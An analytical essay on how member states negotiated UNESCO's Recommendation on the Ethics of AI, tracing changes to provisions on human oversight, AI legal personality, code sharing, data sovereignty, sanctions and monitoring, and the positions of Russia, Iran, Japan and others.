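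The extension matters because many decisions, such as deporting someone or demolishing a house, are hard to undo but are not matters of life and death. In August, GPD welcomed the rule on ceding life and death decisions but still thought it "isn't strong enough". It asked for human determination and oversight wherever an AI decision might have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights.

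GPD did not discuss the wider wording of paragraph 26, which arguably covers its own example because nobody can give back years spent in prison. But GPD's criticism holds for reversible decisions. If a welfare agency's software stops a family's benefits, for example, the family may win the money back on appeal, so paragraph 26 does not clearly require a human to make the original decision. Paragraph 38 would let the family put their case to a member of staff afterwards, but they may have missed a rent payment by then.

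The two paragraphs are also slightly inconsistent. Paragraph 26 applies final human determination to life and death decisions without exception, whereas "as a rule" in paragraph 36 implies exceptions. The negotiators may have been thinking of systems that have to act faster than a person can, such as emergency braking in a car, but they gave no examples and did not put the same qualification in paragraph 26.

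### From "weaponization" to "dual use"

Armed forces would have the most use for such an exception, and the approved text does not mention weapons. In paragraph 2, "security and policing" and "dual use" replaced "weaponization" in the list of ethical issues, which added the police but made the reference to the military less explicit. "Dual use" describes image-recognition software that can guide either a delivery drone or an armed one, but not a system built only to select targets.

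Paragraph 5 of the approved text adds the aim of stimulating the "peaceful use" of AI. During the Intersessional Consultations, a few states proposed further references to "peace, security and stability", and in June one of them asked the plenary to mention AI's impact on all three in the preamble. The majority refused both times because it thought the text already covered the subject. Geingos did not name the states in her report to UNESCO.

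### Legal personality for AI systems

Objections to the provisions on liability and disclosure had little effect. Japan, Singapore, Russia and Iran all had concerns recorded, but only Iran got wording added to these paragraphs, and it had asked for that wording to go elsewhere.

Japan was concerned about paragraph 68, under which AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves". Legal personality allows a company, for example, to own property, make contracts and be sued. The experts had opposed giving it to AI since May 2020, and there was a strong consensus in the Intersessional Consultations for keeping the provision in order to uphold human oversight.

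If a delivery robot with legal personality injured a pedestrian, its manufacturer could try to avoid liability by arguing that the pedestrian should sue the robot, which might own nothing. Paragraph 68 therefore places ultimate responsibility on "natural or legal persons". Global Issues explained that this phrase means humans, but a legal person can also be a company, so the paragraph doesn't guarantee that any individual will be held responsible for the harm.

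Japan commented that states should leave open the question of AI systems' legal status, because there was no international consensus and it might become relevant later. Japan had a point about consistency, because the negotiators left AI undefined in paragraph 2 to allow for new technology but settled the legal status of all future systems in paragraph 68. However, the text is not binding, so a state could still change its mind. Geingos recorded Japan's comment, but the wording stayed the same.

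### Sharing code and datasets

The experts had changed their position on sharing code. In May 2020 they wrote that transparency "does not usually include sharing specific code or datasets". By September, after the public consultation, they had written that it might require such sharing where they foresaw serious harm to human rights. Paragraph 39 of the approved text keeps this idea but makes "serious threats" the condition and drops the word "specific".

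Member states thought it important to keep the sentence. Singapore objected that the sentence did not make clear who should receive the code or data. It argued that, without this detail, a general requirement might infringe privacy and intellectual property rights and compromise cybersecurity.

The objection was reasonable, because showing a hospital's training data to a regulator bound by confidentiality is very different from publishing patients' records online, and paragraph 39 doesn't distinguish between the two. Adding words such as "with the competent authorities" would have solved much of the problem, but would also have shut out journalists and independent researchers. As the sentence is worded, though, transparency only "may" require sharing, and only in serious cases.

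Singapore's objection was recorded, but the sentence stayed. Other changes since the first draft partly address the objection. Paragraph 39 now refers to giving appropriate information to "the respective addressees", and paragraph 38 adds privacy to the principles that states may have to balance against transparency. Geingos does not attribute either change to Singapore.

### Telling governments about algorithmic decisions

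Iran wanted paragraph 38 to provide that "States" as well as "People" should be told of algorithmic decisions, because states are responsible for national security and stability.

A rule like this could help a government supervise foreign platforms that decide which of its citizens' posts to remove. It could also give the government a record of decisions about individuals, including people it wanted to watch. Iran cited security, not consumer protection, which makes the second use harder to dismiss. The word "States" was not added, and Geingos recorded Iran's view.

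Iran did influence another part of paragraph 38. In June it asked to add "with extra-territorial impacts" after "the private sector" in paragraph 61, on human rights in national AI laws, to address companies that operate internationally. Most states refused because the addition would have left out companies without such an impact, but they approved a reference to systems "with extra-territorial impact" in paragraph 38. Its call for greater transparency therefore expressly covers AI systems that affect people in other countries.

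### Whistle-blowers

Rules on disclosure often depend on insiders. If a company's model wrongly flags members of one ethnic group for fraud, an engineer may know long before any regulator has reason to ask for the code. Paragraph 43 lists "whistle-blowers protection" among the mechanisms for holding people accountable for AI systems.

The phrase is not in the first draft. Geingos reported that states agreed in the Intersessional Consultations to "retain" it, which suggests that it was already in the revised draft, perhaps because a government had asked for it in writing, though she sometimes uses the word "retain" loosely. The states agreed to it because some countries could treat whistle-blowers as a threat.

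Russia and Iran replied that their legislation had no such distinction, so the provision would be meaningless for them. Geingos recorded the concern, and the phrase stayed. Their description of their domestic law may have been accurate, but it was a weak reason to object. Many of the Recommendation's provisions call for governments to create protections they don't yet have, and engineers have more need of a whistle-blower law in countries without one.

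## National sovereignty, development and how far states commit themselves

### "On a voluntary basis"

Russia and Iran lost the argument over whistle-blowers, but Russia did get the phrase "on a voluntary basis" added to the sentence that asks states to apply the Recommendation, in the second of three operative paragraphs after the preamble. Russia wanted to underline that the document was not binding. Geingos reported to UNESCO that several states thought this was already obvious, but everyone accepted the addition.

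The phrase adds almost nothing legally, and states must still report at intervals the General Conference sets, according to the Polish National Commission for UNESCO's *Sztuczna inteligencja*.

The phrase matters a little more politically. Under paragraph 9 of the text that UNESCO's meeting approved, actors are expected to promote its values through new laws and regulations "where needed and appropriate". A justice ministry drafting such a law can now expect a sceptical finance ministry to quote the word "voluntary". The adoption procedure also required little of governments. According to UNESCO, the 193 member states adopted the text by acclamation, without a counted vote.

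### Constitutions and constitutional practice

The same sentence asks states to act in line with their "constitutional practice and governing structures". The draft at one point said "constitutions" instead. Some delegates objected that not every country has a written constitution and that UNESCO's rules of procedure use "constitutional practice", so the meeting switched to that phrase. This restored the experts' wording, since UNESCO's first draft had used the phrase twice in this paragraph.

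Poland and Morocco asked Geingos to record their concern that international law should comply with constitutions, not with constitutional practices. They thought the text could have kept both terms. Taken literally, their claim conflicts with the rule that a state cannot normally use its constitution to justify breaking a treaty. They may have meant only that states should apply international norms in ways their constitutions allow.

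The distinction they drew between a constitution and constitutional practice is real, though. For example, a constitution might require parliament to approve new surveillance powers, even though presidents have granted them by decree for years. A president who authorised a face-recognition system by decree could then claim to be following constitutional practice, but not the constitution.

### The clause on business

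The third operative paragraph covers companies and other non-state bodies. In the first draft, states were to "ensure assumption of responsibilities by all stakeholders, including private sector companies". In the approved text, states are to "engage" all stakeholders, including business enterprises, so that those stakeholders "play their respective roles".

Suppose a firm sells a city software that wrongly marks tenants as fraudsters. A government that takes no action against the firm has plainly failed to meet the first version. Under the second, the government could reply that it had invited the firm to a consultation, and that compensating tenants was not part of the firm's role. However, paragraph 61 still contains stronger wording, which provides that the private sector "must respect, protect and promote human rights".

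Geingos described the discussion of this clause as intensive. Most delegates did not want to weaken it too much, noting that the Recommendation was not binding and that the previous paragraph now included "on a voluntary basis". Russia had already established that no state had to apply the Recommendation, which weakened its complaint that parts of the text would be hard to apply. Geingos recorded the complaint as a reservation.

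The majority's position makes sense for a non-binding text. Treaties often need exceptions because breaking them has legal consequences. A recommendation has force mainly because citizens and other governments can compare what a state does with what it accepted, and each added qualification makes that comparison harder.

However, a government has good reason to bargain over a recommendation as if it were a treaty if it expects voluntary norms to become binding. According to paragraph 69, the norms that states draw up with companies and researchers "can mature into best practices, laws and regulations".

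In several places, the majority did not keep the stronger wording of UNESCO's first draft in the approved text. Geingos names the state behind only one of the changes below.

| Subject | First draft | Approved text | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the Recommendation | States "apply the provisions" | They do so "on a voluntary basis" | Russia |
| Ethical principles (paragraph 135) | States and others "must" respect them | They "should" respect them | Unknown |
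| Solidarity of technologically advanced countries with the least advanced (paragraph 28) | An "obligation" | A "responsibility" | Unknown |
| Legal framework for cooperation | States should develop an international one | No such provision | Unknown |
| Comparison of countries' policies | UNESCO could help with "a comparative index" | No index | Unknown |

Dropping the legal framework was potentially the most important of these changes. The experts had wanted states to "develop and implement" one, with special attention to poorer countries, and the framework could have led to a treaty.

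### Open data and domestic law

Paragraph 75 asks states to promote open data, which anyone may use and share, such as a city's air-quality readings. In June, Russia and Iran wanted to add a reference to domestic legislation because they believed progress on open data had to be in line with national law.

A large majority of states refused the amendments, arguing that the Recommendation was not binding and that everyone understood each country's law would be respected. Geingos reported to UNESCO that these states had also discussed similar amendments in the Intersessional Consultations and agreed not to weaken the text. Only Russia asked her to note its concern.

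They could have added that the amendment was circular. Paragraph 75 asks governments to consider reviewing their rules on access to information. If a country's law makes air-quality readings secret, that law is one of the rules to review. Under the Russian and Iranian amendment, the government could have answered that this same law did not permit more openness.

The majority was less consistent in other paragraphs. Paragraph 30 covers access to data "in accordance with relevant national, regional and international legal frameworks", and paragraph 32, on privacy, has a similar phrase. Neither phrase was in the first draft. Russia and Iran therefore already had part of what they wanted, though not in the paragraph on open data.

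### "Data sovereignty" in paragraph 46

Paragraph 46 gives governments much more control over data than a reference to domestic law in paragraph 75 would have. In the first draft, the paragraph defined "data sovereignty" as states regulating the data "generated within or passing through their territories", in compliance with international law and with respect for privacy. The approved text no longer uses the term but still gives states this power.

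The new wording is firmer in some ways. In the first draft, international law and sovereignty "should" be respected. Under the new wording, international law and "national sovereignty" "must" be respected. States "can regulate" data, so what was a definition is now a permission. The words "passing through" remain, so if an email from Kenya to Brazil crosses a third country by cable, that country may regulate it under paragraph 46, provided that it respects the right to privacy and international law.

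The experts had used "data sovereignty" a second time, in a paragraph on personal data that balanced it against the free flow of information. The corresponding paragraph of the approved text (73) refers instead to keeping "individuals in control of their personal data". Paragraph 47 adds respect for Indigenous Peoples' "self-governance of their data", where relevant. Individuals and communities therefore share control over data with the state, although paragraph 46 does not set out what happens when they disagree.

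Geingos does not mention paragraph 46, and the changes may have come from the Secretariat's revision. There is no direct evidence of a trade between governments that disliked the phrase "data sovereignty" and governments that wanted its substance, although the result looks like one.

### Foreign companies

Iran's interest in national control extended to companies based abroad. The states that rejected Iran's amendment to paragraph 61 pointed out that paragraph 120 already dealt with this concern.

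Paragraph 120 is mainly about monopolies, but its last sentence covers exports. Developers in countries with ethical standards for AI should follow them when selling to or operating in countries that may have none, while respecting those countries' laws. For example, if a company's home country bans software that reads pupils' emotions, the company should not sell it to schools in a country that has never considered the matter.

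The sentence, which was not in the first draft, covers only developers whose home countries have "established or adopted ethical standards on AI", so a developer from a country without any seems free to export what it likes. The negotiators probably had national standards in mind. If adopting the Recommendation also counted, every UNESCO member would have such standards and this gap would close.

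### The Tunis Agenda and the internet indicators

Iran also had doubts about who should make the rules inside a country. The first draft left data protection frameworks to "regulatory agencies". Paragraph 33 of the approved text calls for "a multi-stakeholder approach", in which companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside the government.

States agreed on this in the Intersessional Consultations, but Iran asked Geingos to record that it understood the term in the sense of the Tunis Agenda. The Agenda treats policy authority over the internet as a sovereign right of states and gives companies and civil society more limited roles. On Iran's reading, which paragraph 33 doesn't exclude, a ministry could consult a privacy group about a data protection law without having to give it a share in the decision.

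Iran was too late to have the Tunis Agenda named in the preamble, but it lost little by the omission. The preamble notes the UN General Assembly's 2015 review of the World Summit on the Information Society, which produced the Agenda.

In the same preambular paragraph, Iran wanted to delete the reference to the Internet Universality Indicators, arguing that there was no consensus on them. UNESCO developed the indicators to assess a country's internet policy, and multi-stakeholder participation is one of the four principles they rest on. The other states kept the reference, and Geingos recorded Iran's position in her report for UNESCO.

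Iran's objection had some basis. According to the preamble, the General Conference endorsed the principles in 2015, but only a UNESCO programme on media development endorsed the indicators, in 2018. The delegates could have cut this reference, as they cut the preamble's references to the OECD and many other bodies, but they were probably more willing to defend UNESCO's own work than other organisations' lists.

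### Sanctions

During the Intersessional Consultations, a few states proposed language against "unilateral coercive measures". Governments under sanctions use this term for trade bans, asset freezes and similar pressure that one or more states apply without authority from the UN Security Council. Such measures can affect AI directly, for example by preventing a university in a sanctioned country from buying advanced chips or renting computing power from a foreign cloud company, even for medical research.

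The majority replied that sanctions were a matter of international law and security, outside the mandate of UNESCO and of the Recommendation. Paragraph 1 supports this by limiting the text to issues "within UNESCO's mandate", a restriction absent from the first draft. But the delegates had not been strict about the mandate elsewhere. The approved text covers monopolies and tax regimes, and paragraph 60 asks governments to make it easier for AI specialists to travel to international meetings.

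In June, Iran tried again in four places, three in the preamble and one after paragraph 80, which covers cooperation for development. A few states supported it, but most did not. As a compromise, the delegates added "including through multilateralism" to a preambular paragraph on global cooperation. Iran still asked Geingos to record its view that sanctions hinder cooperation and hold back AI in the countries they affect.

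The added words are very mild. An Iranian delegate could present their support for multilateralism as implicit disapproval of unilateral sanctions, while a delegate from a country that imposes sanctions could read it as ordinary praise for the United Nations. The words would not help a company decide whether it may sell chips to an Iranian laboratory.

The same paragraph also changed in a way that probably mattered more. The first draft called for AI strategies that were "not guided only by national and commercial interests and economic competition". The approved text calls for "national AI strategies" to be "guided by ethical principles" and does not criticise national interests. Geingos does not explain this change.

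### The UN Charter

Iran had more success with the UN Charter. It proposed naming the Charter in several paragraphs that mentioned international law. Most states replied that international law already included the Charter, but they added it to paragraph 9 after the April session, following what Geingos called a "strong request".

In June, Iran asked for a further reference to the UN Charter in paragraph 141, the last in the Recommendation. Under that paragraph, nothing in the text may prejudice "States' obligations or rights under international law", a protection the first draft lacked. The Charter includes the principles of sovereign equality and non-intervention, so naming it there would have given governments a convenient reply to foreign criticism of how they use AI.

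The other delegates thought paragraph 141 was the wrong place for Iran's reference to the UN Charter. They agreed instead to add a line to the preamble, "Guided by the purposes and principles of the Charter of the United Nations". Iran got the Charter mentioned twice, but not in paragraph 141, where lawyers could most easily use it. A government can still invoke the Charter under that paragraph because the Charter is part of international law.

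### Development and peace

Iran had more support when it asked for the right to development, the idea that people and countries are entitled to take part in and benefit from economic and social progress. Supporters of the right argued that the United Nations had recognised it as a human right and that AI directly affects development, which makes the right especially important for poorer countries.

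States disagreed about where to put the right to development in the Recommendation. Geingos reported to UNESCO that they added the word "development" to two preambular paragraphs and listed the UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development in a third. The right therefore appears only in the title of that declaration. This fits the delegates' reluctance to call something a right unless it was in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which does not include a right to development.

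Other changes since the first draft follow the same pattern. The experts' version of one sentence in the preamble was concerned only with people. The preamble now says that "no country and no one should be left behind" and asks for fair access to AI technologies. But poorer countries lost the "obligation of solidarity" and the proposed legal framework, which would both have been more useful to a government asking a richer one for help.

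The majority refused further references to "peace, security and stability" partly on the grounds that the preamble already mentioned "peace and security". But the preamble uses those words to describe UNESCO's purpose, whereas the request made in June concerned the effects of AI. The preamble's wording does not address the risk that an AI system could start a crisis by, for example, spreading false reports of a border clash. The majority had a better argument in paragraph 5, which concerns the peaceful use of AI systems. Some delegates may also have distrusted the word "stability", which governments can use to justify controlling what people read.

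### Assessment and monitoring

Russia raised many objections to the provisions on follow-up. Under paragraph 49, UNESCO will develop a readiness assessment to examine how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation, and will support work on an ethical impact assessment for AI systems. The monitoring section also covers both tools and adds a method for judging whether AI policies work.

Russia wanted UNESCO to offer the two assessments only "upon request". It also thought that evaluation was not UNESCO's job, that the monitoring section put too much emphasis on it, and that such an extensive section was premature for such a new subject. Al Mulla did not open Russia's new amendments for discussion because Russia had asked for them after the deadline, and Russia reserved its position.

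Many states answered that UNESCO regularly sets standards, develops methods and trains officials. They also pointed out that paragraph 49 already referred to "interested Member States", a phrase added during the Intersessional Consultations. At the delegates' request, UNESCO's assistant director-general then explained that the organisation's role was to support states with practical tools, as it had for many earlier instruments.

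The difference between "interested" and "upon request" is small. "Interested" lets UNESCO offer a government an assessment, while "upon request" means it has to wait for the government to ask. Neither lets UNESCO assess a country against its will. But Russia was right that the qualification was incomplete, because "interested" appears in paragraph 49 but not in paragraph 131, where the monitoring section describes the same tools.

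By then, Russia also had much less reason for its broader worry about evaluation. The "comparative index" in UNESCO's first draft, which could have ranked governments against one another, had been removed. The experts' "globally accepted" methodologies had become "UNESCO" methodologies, which implies less obligation for countries that don't want them. The first draft simply listed possible monitoring bodies, such as an observatory, but under paragraph 134 states "may wish to consider" them.

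UNESCO has since built both tools, which its *Readiness Assessment Methodology* calls the core pillars of implementation. They cover a country's existing laws, policies and institutions as well as the AI systems themselves. The document also sets out which national bodies should take part and how UNESCO and the country divide the work. This is clearly evaluation, as Russia had complained, but it depends on the country's cooperation.

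Governments in Latin America, for example, have taken up the text by choice. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that countries of Latin America and the Caribbean expressly aligned themselves with UNESCO's principles in the Santiago Declaration of 2023. They also set up a working group to create a regional council on AI, and adopted a roadmap at a second summit in Montevideo in 2024. But according to Natorski, only 17 states are represented in this arrangement, and Argentina, Costa Rica and many Caribbean countries are absent although they took part in the first summit.

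### Natorski's two kinds of compromise

In a 2024 article in the journal *Democratization*, Michal Natorski tried to explain how governments with such different views agreed on a text. He used states' written positions and recordings of their deliberations, which provide evidence of what delegates said that Geingos's summary does not. He drew on the work of the French sociologist Luc Boltanski, who studies how people justify themselves in disputes.

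Natorski places the states' preferences between liberal and "sovereignist" views. He attributes their "fragile" agreements to two kinds of compromise, "structural normative hybridity" and "situated normative ambiguity", and argues that together these connected large normative structures with the debates during the negotiations. On a plain reading, hybridity means that a text combines norms from different political outlooks, while ambiguity lets each side interpret the wording in its own way, as with "AI systems as systems" in paragraph 2.

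The sentence on voluntary application is a good test of hybridity. It leaves each state free to act within its own constitutional practice, as a sovereignist would want, but requires it to conform with "international human rights law", as a liberal would want. Russia supplied one part, and the sentence won general acceptance. But the objection from Poland and Morocco doesn't fit a simple division between sovereignists and liberals, because Poland, a member of the European Union, wanted more protection for national constitutions on this point than Russia had asked for.

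The phrase "including through multilateralism" is a nearly perfect example of ambiguity, since Iran and the states that impose sanctions could both accept it. It also complicates Natorski's later handbook chapter, which contrasts a sovereignist approach that Russia, Iran and others defended with a multilateral one that mostly Western countries promoted. Natorski writes that Russia and Iran consistently tried to obstruct the talks and that both have since opposed UN General Assembly resolutions on AI. But in this case Iran received a reference to multilateralism as a concession, and it had pressed harder than anyone for the UN Charter.

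Natorski's judgement about obstruction deserves weight because he had the recordings. Geingos's report shows a more mixed record, since other states partly accepted several of Iran's proposals.

Paragraph 75 passed by consensus without either kind of compromise. The majority gave Russia and Iran no new wording on domestic law, whether hybrid or ambiguous, and Russia settled for having its concern noted in the rapporteur's report.
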